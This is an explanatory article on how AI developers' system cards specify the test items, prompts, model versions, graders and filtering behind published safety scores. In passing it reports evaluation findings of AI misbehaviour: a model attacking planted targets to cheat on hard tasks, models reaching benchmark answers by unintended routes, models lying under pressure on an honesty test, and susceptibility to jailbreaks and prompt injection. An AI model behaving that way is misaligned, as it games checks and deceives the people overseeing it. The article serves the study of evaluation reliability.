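# How precisely AI model release documents identify the tests behind their safety scores

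## What a safety score is made of

When an AI developer releases a model, it usually publishes a document describing how it tested the model, what risks it found and what the model's limitations are. Some companies call this document a system card and others call it a model card, but the difference matters little. The document includes safety scores, which are numbers that measure how often, or how badly, the model behaved unsafely on a defined test. Each score depends on the questions the testers asked, the text they put around the questions, the version of the model they tested and the rules they used to judge the answers.

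In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced the model card as a record of one or two pages that developers would publish with each trained model. They asked for test datasets that outsiders could obtain, a statement of any filtering (such as dropping images without faces) and the decision thresholds behind the reported figures. Cards now run far longer and differ widely in what they cover. The system cards collected in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) average about 30,700 words.

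Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives Fable 5.1 an "overall harmless response rate" of 94.67%. The testers sent the model single requests that were harmful or clearly broke Anthropic's usage policy, in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and measured the share of responses that did not help with the requested harm. Roughly 53 responses per thousand failed. The next column of the same table gives a second rate for the same model, 99.53%, or about 5 failures per thousand.

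The model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, are the same in both columns. For the lower score, the testers used the API, the interface for software developers, with no instructions before the request. For the higher score, they used the setup of claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat site, where the model first receives a system prompt containing standing instructions from the company, some of them about safety. That text alone is associated with an elevenfold difference in failures. Both scores are real, because they describe what different customers get.

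To trust either figure, a reader still needs to know how many requests there were, whether the testers dropped any, who judged the responses, and what counted as helping. The definition of helping matters a lot here. Anthropic calls its grading "deliberately conservative" and reports that Fable 5.1 tended to refuse an explicit request and then give related practical details. In one case, the model declined to name an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. Many of the failed responses actively discouraged drug use. A more lenient judge would have passed some of them, raising the score without any change in the model.

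### The formula

Most safety scores are averages of the same form:

**score = (1/n) × Σ g(x, M(t(x)))**, where the sum runs over the n retained items x.

Suppose a company writes 200 questions to test whether its AI kitchen assistant gives safe advice about food.

- **x is a test item**, one case in the test. It may be a request, a whole conversation, or a task with its environment. Here, one item is "I left cooked rice on the counter overnight. Can I still eat it?"
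- **t is the prompt template**, the fixed text, including any system prompt, that testers place around an item before the model sees it. The company's template reads "You are a friendly cooking assistant. Keep answers short." The full text that reaches the model is t(x).
- **M is the model with its settings.** Strictly it is one model snapshot, a fixed version of the weights, as distinct from a product name whose contents may change. The settings include how much randomness goes into the choice of words and how long the model may reason before it answers. If the test involves tools, M also takes in the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps. The response, M(t(x)), might be "Better not, rice left out that long can make you ill."
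- **g is the grader**, the person, program or language model that judges each response. The grader applies a rubric, the written rules, including any cut-off. This rubric awards 1 if the reply advises against eating the rice and 0 if it doesn't, so the reply above earns a 1.

Which results are "retained" is another choice. Filtering means leaving out items or results before calculating the score. Suppose a server fault leaves ten of the 200 responses empty. If the company drops them and 171 of the other 190 pass, the score is 90%. If it counts them as failures, the score is 85.5%. The rubric also affects the score. If 8 of the 19 replies that failed said something like "probably fine, but I'd throw it out", a rubric that accepts such hedged advice raises the 90% to 94.2%. All three figures could honestly be labelled "safe food advice rate".

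Some tests fit the formula less easily. In Anthropic's tests of longer conversations, another model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays the user and writes each message from a specification by the company's policy experts. The simulated user is therefore part of the test, and a pushier one would make it harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's training to refuse) in which the model passes only if it resists every one of n attacks. The formula still works if the n attacks are treated as a single item, but the score then depends heavily on n. A model with an independent 99% chance of resisting each attack would score 99% when n is 1 and about 86% when n is 15.

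### How one label covers different numbers

The kitchen figures are invented, but developers' own documents contain real cases for each part of the formula.

Changing the template can change the gap between two models' scores as well as the scores themselves. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on simulated office tasks and counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases. Without a policy in the instructions on when to stop and ask for approval, the rates were 18.8% for Sol and 3.4% for Astra. Adding the policy lowered the rates to 8.0% and 3.0%, which narrowed the gap from 15.4 percentage points to 5.0.

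It can be unclear which model M refers to. When the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 blocked a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer in its place. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis included those substitute answers in its scores. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one with the substitutes and one that counted every refusal as a failure. These were tests of ability, where a refusal lowers the score, but the same refusals would have raised the score on a test of harmful requests.

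A grading change can be isolated almost perfectly in the card for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had reported 83.97% on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and then found three more answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. The company marked them wrong without running the test again, and the score became 83.73%. Items, template, model and responses all stayed as they were. (A shift of 0.24 points from three answers also implies a test of around 1,250 questions, so a careful changelog can give away more than the headline figure does.)

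Even the final arithmetic can reverse a ranking. HealthBench is a public test of the quality and safety of health answers, and its grading tends to favour long ones, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 and Astra 56.9 before the adjustment, but GPT-5.5 scored 56.5 and Astra 58.3 after it. OpenAI publishes both versions, so readers can see that the ranking depends on the adjustment.

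### Auditing, running again and comparing

People want to do different things with a published score, and what they need to know depends on which.

Auditing a score means checking that the stated procedure gave the stated number. The auditor can do this without running the model, but needs the developer's files: the items, the responses, the verdict on each response, the calculation, and a list of whatever the developer left out and why. The auditor also needs evidence that the files belong to the model and prompts in question. A provenance record would supply most of this. It is a structured record that ties a score to the exact model, items, prompts, settings, grader and calculation that produced it.

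The public can sometimes check part of a score unaided. OpenAI states that its HealthBench adjustment subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. Astra's answers averaged 1,760 characters, which adds about 1.4 points and raises its score from 56.9 to the printed 58.3. But this arithmetic can't show whether the scored responses came from a correctly configured run. On September 22, 2026, almost three weeks after the card came out, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench values because it had misconfigured the original run.

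Rerunning the test can reveal that sort of fault. Whoever reruns it needs the items, the template, the settings, any scaffold, the grader with its rubric, and access to the same snapshot of the model, but not the original responses. The new score will seldom match the old one exactly, because model outputs are partly random, so they also need to know how many responses the first score was based on and how large a difference chance could produce.

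Anthropic's two scores for Fable 5.1 show how hard it is to interpret a margin of error on its own. The margin is ±0.73 points for the API score and ±0.08 for the claude.ai score. If both scores were based on the same number of independent responses, the first margin would be a little over three times the second, but it is nine times as large. Presumably the number of responses or the method of calculating the margin differed; the table doesn't show which.

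To compare scores across models or releases, a reader needs to know that everything except the model stayed the same. This is separate from whether the test is public. Scores from two companies that run the same public test with different templates shouldn't be compared. But if a company runs two of its models through a secret test under identical conditions, the difference in their scores is informative to readers who trust the company's account of those conditions.

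Readers are most likely to go wrong when they compare scores from different dates. The September card gives harmless response rates on claude.ai of 99.53% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 99.54% for the older Claude Fable 5, so it shows no improvement. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, however, Anthropic gave Fable 5 a rate of 98.51%. Comparing Fable 5.1 with that earlier figure would make failures seem to have dropped by two thirds. Anthropic attributes such differences between cards to "routine evaluation updates", but doesn't specify in the table which component it updated.

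When a test changes, the usual remedy is a re-run baseline, which is an earlier model's score measured again on the current version of the test. This works only if the earlier model has not changed too. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that its comparison values for models still in service come from their latest versions, so "OpenAI o3" in that card may differ slightly from the o3 that was launched.

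A score may pass an audit and still be impossible for the public to reproduce. Some test items are dangerous to publish, such as requests for help with biological weapons. Others raise privacy problems because they come from real users. OpenAI, for example, bases its main set of difficult safety tests on conversations representative of its production data. Publishing items also lets developers train on them, after which a high score may reflect memorization. An old snapshot of the model may also be unavailable outside the company. A developer can still let an auditor recount the verdicts under a confidentiality agreement. The public then has to rely on the auditor, which is weaker than checking for oneself but much stronger than relying on the developer alone.

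### Three levels of disclosure

How fully a document specifies a component can be sorted into three levels.

A component is **exactly identified** if the document describes it precisely enough that two people with full access would arrive at the same file, text or model. A version number, the printed text of a prompt, or a hash can do this. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. A developer could exactly identify its test items without publishing them by releasing their hash, which an auditor could later use to confirm that the file on the developer's server was the right one.

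A component is **described** if the document narrows the possibilities but more than one thing would fit. It is **not stated** if the reader has to guess. For its tests of disallowed content, the GPT-5 card mentions only "LLM-based grading models", which describes the grader. For a test of factual accuracy, it names o3 as the grader and prints the grading prompts. This identifies the prompts exactly and the grader almost exactly, since o3 was a live product whose contents could change.

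Here are the levels for Fable 5.1's 94.67%, going by the section of the card that reports the test:

| Component | What Anthropic states | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Harmful single requests in 16 policy areas and seven named languages; no count or dataset version | Described |
| Filtering | Nothing about dropped items or failed responses | Not stated |
| Prompt template | No system prompt or other product instructions | Exactly identified |
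| Model snapshot | The final snapshot | Exactly identified |
| Run settings | Thinking on, production safeguards off; nothing on randomness or repeated runs | Described |
| Grader | No person, program or model named | Not stated |
| Rubric | A response passes if it did not facilitate the harm; "deliberately conservative" | Described |
| Calculation | Share of prompts, with a margin; no method for the margin | Described |

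Some of these entries are judgement calls. "The final snapshot" counts as exact because there can be only one, but Anthropic provides no hash, so an outsider could not confirm that a given copy was the right one. The entries for items and grading might also improve if the reader consulted earlier cards. Anthropic calls its method "largely similar" to the one in the Opus 5 card, where it uses the same words about the card for Claude Sonnet 5. A reader who consults both cards still has to find out how the methods differ.

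For the claude.ai score of 99.53%, only the template's level in the table changes, dropping from exactly identified to described. Anthropic ran that test with a "near-final" version of the site's system prompt, and several drafts could fit that phrase. This ambiguity matters because the system prompt is what distinguishes the two scores.

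## Test items: dataset versions, subsets and exclusions

Anthropic describes its harmful-request test as covering 16 policy areas and seven languages. Many different sets of questions would fit that description, so identifying the exact set would take several more details.

Identifying a dataset usually starts with its name and version. OSWorld, a test of how well models operate a computer, has an original and a revised edition, and in February 2026 Anthropic corrected its card for Claude Opus 4.6 so that every mention read "OSWorld-Verified". Version numbers can also be ambiguous, because maintainers sometimes correct a question without changing the number. A repository revision (the identifier that an online file store gives to each saved state of its files) or a hash of the data file identifies the exact data. If the testers used only part of the file, they also need to list the identifiers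 of the items they used, or of those they left out, with reasons. If the dataset mixes languages or media, readers need to know how many items there are of each, because a model may handle English requests well and Hindi ones badly, and its average then depends on the mix.

A benchmark's name alone is not enough to identify which prompts a model was tested on. AdvBench, a popular jailbreak test set, has 520 harmful prompts, but *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring* (2024) reports results on 50 of them, following earlier papers. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among the 520. A random sample of 50 would contain about two of these, but a hand-picked sample could contain all 24 or none. A model especially likely to comply with bomb-making requests would get very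 different scores on a sample with all 24 and a sample with none.

A count of the test items run and omitted, even without a list of them, lets readers work out the possible range of a model's score on the full set. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cybersecurity part of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company ran only 35 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public hacking test, because of infrastructure constraints. The model solved all 35, so its score on the full set would have been between 87.5%, if it had failed the other five, and 100%.

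### Public, modified and private sets

Public benchmarks are the easiest to identify. ExploitGym tests whether AI agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic reports that the benchmark's 869 items include 502 from ordinary applications, 181 from the JavaScript engine in Chrome and 186 from the Linux kernel. Anyone with a copy of the benchmark can check those totals. A mismatch would show that their copy differs from the one Anthropic describes, though matching totals wouldn't prove that the files are the same.

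Developers often modify public benchmarks, so a benchmark's name can be misleading. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took "a subset of the most difficult problems" from ExploitGym and planted a second target in the surrounding test software to see whether a model that was struggling would cheat. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI doesn't state how many problems it chose or which ones, and Sol might have attacked the planted targets less often on easier problems.

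OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports that the company rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, from the ProtocolQA dataset, as open-ended questions. The open-ended versions are harder, so scores on them can't be compared with scores on the originals.

CharXiv is a set of questions about charts, but OpenAI removes the charts and counts how often the model answers anyway, so the test measures honesty instead of chart reading. The GPT-5 card gives one figure per model, 9% for gpt-5-thinking and 87% for o3. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI split the prompts by how strictly they dictated the form of the answer ("Only output an integer", for example). GPT-5.2 Thinking answered without a chart on 88.8% of the strict prompts and 54% of the lenient ones, while GPT-5.1 Thinking answered on about 34% of both. The newer model would seem 20 percentage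 points worse if tested only on lenient prompts, and nearly 55 points worse if tested only on strict ones. The size of the apparent decline therefore depends largely on the mix of prompts, which the GPT-5 card doesn't give.

Readers depend most on the release document's description when a test set is private, built from user traffic or from red-teaming (simulated attacks by testers). OpenAI's main safety scores come from its Production Benchmarks, long conversations in several languages that resemble difficult cases from real use. The company built them around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

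A second kind of traffic-based set shows that the warning is justified. In its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used prompts meant to represent ordinary conversations and estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy. GPT-5.2 Thinking had scored 0.859 on the harassment part of the Production Benchmarks. Both figures could be labelled "harassment safety, from production data", but the second implies a failure rate about 300 times as high. Although the models differ, most of the gap presumably comes from the choice of conversations.

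OpenAI doesn't give the size of the Production Benchmarks, but the scores suggest how many items one category has. For personal data, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and the GPT-5.2 card contain only three different values across all the models: 0.931, 0.966 and 1.000. These match 27, 28 and 29 out of 29, the smallest set that could produce them, though a multiple of 29 could too. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 1.000 in the November card and 0.931 in the December one. If the category has 29 items, the difference is two conversations.

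A developer can report how many items a test contains while keeping the items private. Anthropic says its new private test of influence operations uses 16 scenarios to generate 10 conversations each, or 160 in total. OpenAI says an outside firm, Gray Swan, tested for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads) using 1,810 attacks from its contests in the first two quarters of 2026, covering coding, computer use and tool use. Readers can see from these details how much evidence supports each score, and publishing them gives attackers little help.

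### What OpenAI means by "StrongReject"

The jailbreak test in the GPT-5 card uses the StrongREJECT name, but its items differ from the published ones. Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT because jailbreak researchers were reporting near-perfect success rates that didn't hold up when someone read the responses. They blamed both poor prompts and poor grading, and assembled a new set of requests that a model ought to refuse. A tester combines these requests with jailbreaks and checks whether the model gives useful help.

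For GPT-5, OpenAI kept the test's name and general idea, but inserted known jailbreaks into examples from its own refusal tests and applied its own policy graders.

| | Published StrongREJECT | "StrongReject" in the GPT-5 card |
|---|---|---|
| Source of requests | 70% newly written, 10% from AdvBench, 10% from a collection named DAN, the rest from other work | OpenAI's own refusal tests |
| Number of requests | 313, with at least 50 in each category | Not stated |
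| Categories | Six: violence; crime without violence; trade in illegal goods or services; hateful or harassing content; deception, including disinformation; sexual content | Non-violent crime; violence; abuse, disinformation and hate; sexual content |
| Jailbreaks | 17, each described, in the study with human judges | "Known" jailbreaks, neither named nor counted |
| Conditions for inclusion | Distinct, refused by leading models, answerable and easy to check | Not stated |

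A reader who ran GPT-5 on the 313 published requests would be running a different test from OpenAI's. The source of OpenAI's requests is also uncertain. OpenAI writes that they come from "the above safety refusal eval", but the card describes two such sets above that line, a standard one that recent models pass almost perfectly and the much harder Production Benchmarks.

Souly and colleagues included only requests that leading models refused when asked plainly, so if a model complies with the jailbroken version, the jailbreak is probably the reason. OpenAI mentions no such condition. If some of its requests get unsafe answers even without a jailbreak, the failure rate partly measures weakness to plain requests rather than to jailbreaks.

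OpenAI has used the name StrongReject for other tests too. Its *Safety evaluations hub*, a web page last updated in May 2025, describes StrongReject as an academic benchmark and reports how safe the model is against the most effective 10% of jailbreaks for each prompt. That rule makes the score depend heavily on which jailbreaks are in the collection. The GPT-5 card from August 2025 gives plain pass rates for each category, with gpt-5-thinking between 0.995 and 0.999. In November, OpenAI gave the same model a single score of 0.974. This is too low to be an average of the August scores, so something besides the averaging had changed.

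In its December card, OpenAI calls the test "StrongReject filtered" and explains that it dropped examples on which all its models, including the older GPT-4o, were consistently safe. Two of the scores, 0.850 for an October version of GPT-5 Instant and 0.976 for GPT-5.1 Instant, are identical to those in the November card, while the score for GPT-5.1 Thinking fell slightly, from 0.967 to 0.959. The matching scores suggest that OpenAI was probably already using the filter in November, though it didn't mention it then. In its card for GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI went back to the plain label "StrongReject", so a reader can't tell whether the filter applied to the scores of 0.967 and 0.933 it reported for two coding models.

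OpenAI doesn't state how many examples it dropped, but dropping them may have raised the failure rate substantially. Removing examples that every model passes shrinks the total without changing the number of failures. The failure rate of gpt-5-thinking was between 0.1% and 0.5% in August, depending on the category, and 2.6% in November. If the filter alone caused that rise, OpenAI removed between 81% and 96% of the original examples. New prompts, a new grader or a change to the live model could account for some of the rise instead. The number of examples before and after filtering would show how much of the rise came from the filter.

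### Astra's static jailbreak set

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replaced this arrangement with a fixed set of adversarial prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Other AI models, including GPT-Red, wrote the prompts under instructions to jailbreak earlier GPT models. The score is the share of attacks in which the tested model refused to give unsafe help, and OpenAI reports it with a 95% confidence interval.

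Half of the prompts in each risk area come from a held-out attacker, meaning one that OpenAI didn't use to generate training data. This disclosure is valuable because prompts from an unfamiliar attacker give better evidence of how hard the model is to fool in general. A model trained on thousands of prompts from one attacker may learn to recognise patterns in that attacker's prompts, and would then do well on more of them without being any harder for other attackers to fool.

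How much better depends on how unfamiliar the attacker is. OpenAI says the held-out attackers in its separate multi-turn test were "quite different from the attackers used for training". It does not say this about the static set, where the held-out attacker could be closely related to GPT-Red or a completely different system. Averaging across the two halves could also hide a weakness. If a model resisted 99% of the familiar attacks and 91% of the unfamiliar ones, its combined score would be 95%.

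OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts the set contains, and it gives no item list or hash. It also doesn't explain how it chose prompts from the attackers' output, though an attacker that makes thousands of attempts produces many candidates. The confidence intervals allow a rough estimate of the set's size. For example, a score of 95% with a margin of one point either way would suggest about 1,800 independent prompts. But prompts from a single attacker may be variations on a few tricks, in which case 1,800 of them would provide much less information than 1,800 independent prompts.

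The choice of targets also biases comparisons with older models. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail 100 of 1,000 prompts, and their failures are unrelated. Both score 90%. If the testers keep only the 100 prompts that the old model failed, the old model scores 0%, while the new one fails about ten and so scores about 90%. The new model appears far safer, although the two are equally robust. OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem, saying that lower scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are "expected" because the attackers aimed at earlier models. Astra may well be much more robust than Sol, as other tests in the card indicate, but the gap on this set probably overstates the improvement.

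### Filtering

Testers have good reasons to leave out some items, such as those that are flawed. Souly and colleagues found a prompt in an earlier dataset that read "Do I have cancer based on these symptoms?" without listing any symptoms, and another dataset treated a question about marijuana edibles as forbidden although they are legal in many places. A model's result on such an item means little. Tasks that involve software can also stop working. Before testing Claude Fable 5.1 against an automated attacker, Anthropic removed two tasks that had broken when it improved the isolation around the test, and added seven others. It lists these changes and reran the test on three earlier models, but it doesn't give the total number of tasks, so readers can't tell how much of the test changed.

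Duplicates give one question too much weight in the score. AdvBench's 24 bomb requests make up almost 5% of the set, about the share that a whole category might reasonably have.

Contaminated items are test items that appeared in the model's training data. A developer can remove them, or keep them and tell readers. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.2's prompt injection tests came from the same data as the model's training examples. On simulated attacks by email, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.575 and GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.997. OpenAI states that these tests don't measure how well the model generalizes to new attacks, so the increase is mostly evidence that the training worked on the kind of attack it covered. The GPT-5.2 card also describes 350 virology questions from the organisation SecureBio as "fully held-out". Without these two disclosures, readers would have no reason to trust one set more than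 the other.

Refused or blocked items cause the most trouble in tests of ability. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports two scores for Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It scored 93.18% when an older model answered the questions that Fable 5's safeguards had blocked, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. Dropping the refused questions would have given a third figure. For Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the evaluators did report results on "untouched" tasks, which Fable 5 had completed without help. It passed 22.8% of them. The evaluators compared this with GPT-5.5's 23.8% on the same tasks rather than its 24.0% on the full set. This was the right comparison because Fable 5's safeguards had determined which tasks were excluded, and the remaining tasks might have been easier or harder for every model.

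An invented example shows how much exclusions alone can change a score. A company runs a model once on 1,000 harmful requests, and the model responds safely to 900. The company then removes items in five steps, without changing any responses or verdicts.

| Items removed | Items left | Safe responses left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 900 | 90.0% |
| 20 broken requests, all with safe responses | 980 | 880 | 89.8% |
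| 80 duplicates, all with safe responses | 900 | 800 | 88.9% |
| 50 requests found in the training data, all with safe responses | 850 | 750 | 88.2% |
| 50 requests that experts find ambiguous, 10 with safe responses | 800 | 740 | 92.5% |
| 600 requests that every recent model handles safely | 200 | 140 | 70.0% |

A careful tester could defend every step. The company could publish 92.5% by stopping before the last step, or 70% by finishing, and truthfully say either way that it had cleaned the data. Excluding ambiguous requests deserves the most suspicion, because people tend to look for faults in an item when the model has failed it. A review of failures alone will therefore mostly find reasons to raise the score. Deciding on exclusions before seeing the results avoids this.

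If the company publishes the middle two columns, a reader can work back up the table to the original 90% and reverse any exclusion they disagree with. A reader can do neither if the company publishes only the final score and the word "filtered".

Anthropic's September 2026 card describes one subset well, giving both its counts and the rule for choosing it. To test whether models could find and exploit software flaws, Anthropic used roughly 830 entry points from 228 open-source projects in OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for finding bugs automatically. Each entry point had a known input that made the program crash. Claude Mythos 5.1 found at least a crash in 78.7% of trials. This rate applies to software that has a flaw to find, and would probably be lower for programs chosen at random. The set is still in the "described" category because the card gives only an approximate number of entry points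 and doesn't list them.

### What exact files can reveal

Someone has to examine the test files to find faults that the testers never noticed, because counts and selection rules don't reveal them. In November 2026, *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) examined the files of six benchmarks of situational safety, which test whether a model can tell from a picture that a situation is dangerous. For instance, a question about camera settings for photographing trains is harmless if the picture shows that the user is above a rail yard, but alarming if it shows that they are standing on the track.

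The paper examined how much of the safety label could be predicted without looking at the scene. One method used only facts about the image file, such as its width, height, size in bytes and compression quality. Another gave the model the user's request and no image.

A rule based only on image size correctly labelled 82.3% of the 1,200 cases in the chat portion of the MSSBench benchmark. It labelled a situation unsafe if the image's longest side exceeded 640 pixels. Of the seven commercial models that Barrios and Barrios tested, only Claude Opus 5.5 did clearly better, with 88.4%. Two others were statistically level with the rule, and four were worse, including GPT-6.1 Sol at 74.2%. The rule worked because the benchmark's builders took the safe images from COCO, a public collection of photographs, and the unsafe ones from the web, where pictures tend to be larger.

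A rule found by searching through data may fit only that data. To check for this, Barrios and Barrios split the cases in half 200 times, each time choosing the cut-off on one half and testing it on the other. They chose 640 pixels in 197 of the splits, and accuracy on the unseen halves was again 82.3%.

A program could score 82.3% without seeing the pictures, so a good score doesn't establish good judgement. The audit doesn't show that the models themselves relied on image size, however. When Barrios and Barrios padded every image to the same dimensions, the two open models that were best at ranking scenes by danger performed almost as well as before. On the 212 cases where the size rule gives the wrong answer, no commercial model showed a clear drop in accuracy.

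Barrios and Barrios also released a corrected subset of 88 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe image of matching size. The size rule scores 50% on this subset, the same as guessing. Claude Opus 5.5 stays in first place with 92.0%, while Qwen3.8-Flash moves from fifth among the commercial models to second. However, the subset is too small to rank similar models, since differences of up to 4.5 points could be chance and 4.6 points separate second place from fifth.

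None of the other five benchmarks had a comparable flaw in its image files, but the design of some made the safe or unsafe label predictable. In HoliSafe, each pair of cases shares one image, so only the wording of the request can separate safe from unsafe. Without any image, the best model ranked a random unsafe case above a random safe one 91.4% of the time. In MOSSBench, one group of 300 items is entirely safe and another group of 244 is entirely unsafe, so a subset taken from just one group would contain only one label.

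Barrios and Barrios could find this because the builders had published the items. They recommend that builders also publish which items form a pair, along with the source and resolution of each image. A developer with a private set could run the same checks and publish the results, such as the accuracy of the best rule that ignores the content, without revealing any items.

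## Prompts, model versions and run settings

After choosing a test item, testers must decide how to present it to the model. Choosing a system prompt, which is what differs between Claude Fable 5.1's two harmless response rates, is only one part of this.

The table lists these choices and what a document has to record about each. (A token is a piece of text about as long as a short word.)

| Choice | What to record |
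|---|---|
| Prompt template and system prompt | The full text, or a statement that there was none; for a product's prompt, its version |
| Model snapshot | An identifier for the weights, the company that served them and the date |
| Reasoning effort | The level, or whether reasoning was on or off |
| Sampling | Temperature (the amount of randomness in the choice of words), any random seed, and the number of responses per item |
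| Token limit | The maximum length, and how testers treated responses that reached it |
| Tools | A list of them, and whether they could reach the live internet |
| Scaffold | The software's name and version, its internal prompts and the maximum number of steps |
| Turns | How many messages the user sends, who writes them and when the conversation stops |
| Safeguards | Each filter or monitor outside the model, and whether it was on |

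Recording most of this takes a few lines. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) measured how often 19 models refuse questions about biology research. They print their system prompt, which begins "You are a helpful computational biology research assistant" and asks for answers as complete as possible. They also name the saved revision of the file that contains the prompt, explain how they passed it to each company's API, and state that they collected five responses per question at a temperature of 0.7.

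### System prompts in xAI's model cards

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has relied heavily on system prompts for safety. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company describes putting a refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks into the system prompt. It reports separate scores for the API and the web product. The table below sets them beside the scores in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which covers a later model that can work as a single agent or as several agents together. AgentHarm is a set of malicious tasks for models with tools, and AgentDojo tests whether planted instructions can hijack such a model. Lower is safer in every row.

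| Share of harmful requests answered, or of attacks that worked | Grok 4 API | Grok 4 web | Grok 4.20, single agent | Grok 4.20, multi-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same, with a jailbreak in the user's message | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Same, with a jailbreak in the system prompt | 1% | – | 0% | 0% |
| AgentHarm | 14% | – | 30% | – |
| AgentDojo | 2% | – | 33% | – |

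The web product has no score for jailbreaks in the system prompt because its users can't write one.

xAI states that with the policy in its system prompt, Grok 4 refuses "far more harmful requests", and that the warning "greatly reduces" successful attacks. But it gives no figures for Grok 4 without them. A reader can't tell whether the policy cut the answer rate from 5% to zero or from 60% to zero. An outside test suggests that the effect was large. CyberScoop, a trade publication, reports that the security company SplxAI ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and found Grok 4 very easy to jailbreak without a system prompt. Security vendors benefit from alarming findings, though this one agrees with xAI's own description.

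In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI states that it reused the Grok 4 refusal test, ran the model in single-agent mode unless noted, and reported results for the final deployed version. It doesn't state whether the system prompt contained a refusal policy or a warning about jailbreaks.

This omission makes the last two rows of the table hard to interpret. The AgentHarm rate doubled and the AgentDojo rate rose from 2% to 33%. Grok 4.20 may be much easier to hijack than Grok 4, or xAI may have tested Grok 4 with a protective prompt and Grok 4.20 without one. xAI says it trained Grok 4.20 on examples of reasoning about the refusal policy, which would make the prompt less necessary, but that doesn't show what the test prompt contained. The prompt probably also matters more for Grok 4.20 than for Grok 4. When system prompts encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 broke the rules in 32% of xAI's audit scenarios, compared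 with 16% for Grok 4, and xAI attributes the increase to the fact that the newer model follows system prompts more closely.

xAI did publish figures with and without an instruction for a different test. MASK has 1,000 questions that check whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when it is under pressure to lie. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company reports the effect of adding a few sentences, printed in full, that tell the model to answer factual questions truthfully and not to mislead the user.

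| Grok 4 Fast's dishonesty rate on MASK | Deployed system prompt | With the honesty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 47% | 21% |
| Reasoning off | 63% | 54% |

Whether Grok 4 Fast meets xAI's own standard depends on these settings. xAI's risk framework, as quoted in the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK. The model meets that requirement with reasoning on but not with reasoning off, even when it is given the extra instruction.

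The instruction also complicates the comparison with Grok 4, which scored 43%. That looks slightly better than Grok 4 Fast's 47%, but Grok 4 had an instruction to be honest in its prompt and Grok 4 Fast did not. Given such an instruction, Grok 4 Fast scored 21%. The wording may have differed between the two models, so this isn't a clean comparison either, but the published ranking could easily be the wrong way round. (In its description of the method, xAI says that it did implement the honesty instruction in Grok 4 Fast. The results section contradicts this. The sentence closely matches one in the Grok 4 card and is probably a leftover.)

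The settings a company reports can be wrong. In the Grok 4 card, xAI says it translated its harmful requests into several languages. Three months later, xAI disclosed in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) that a settings error had limited the earlier refusal tests to English. On the full multilingual set, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of harmful requests with reasoning turned on and 5% with it off. xAI warns readers not to compare these results with the earlier scores of zero. A log of the items that ran would have exposed the error sooner.

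xAI used its "production system prompt" for Grok 4.1, which describes the prompt without identifying it. The company publishes its consumer prompts in an online repository, so it could have named a version. Without one, a reader has to guess from the dates, and product prompts change quickly. Willison (2025) recorded edits to Grok 4's prompt in July 2025 about how the model should answer questions on its own identity, while the model's name stayed the same. Publication can also lag. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI published its instructions against misuse some time after it had apparently started using them.

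### Changing only the prompt

Weidener and colleagues also tested how much their choice of system prompt mattered by running 36 of their questions on five models under four alternative system prompts. The two Anthropic models' refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points across the four prompts. Refusal rates for the other three models, from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon, varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points, mostly because of a prompt that explicitly told the model to be restrictive about safety. Refusal rates that vary this much are hard to interpret unless the prompt is reported.

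The Anthropic models look stable partly because both refused every question in the upper two of the three risk levels, whatever the prompt. Their overall refusal rates could vary only through the harmless questions, which make up a third of the set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused between 41.7% and 61.7% of these, depending on the prompt. That 20-point range becomes 6.7 points in the overall rate, although a researcher asking harmless questions would notice the full 20-point difference.

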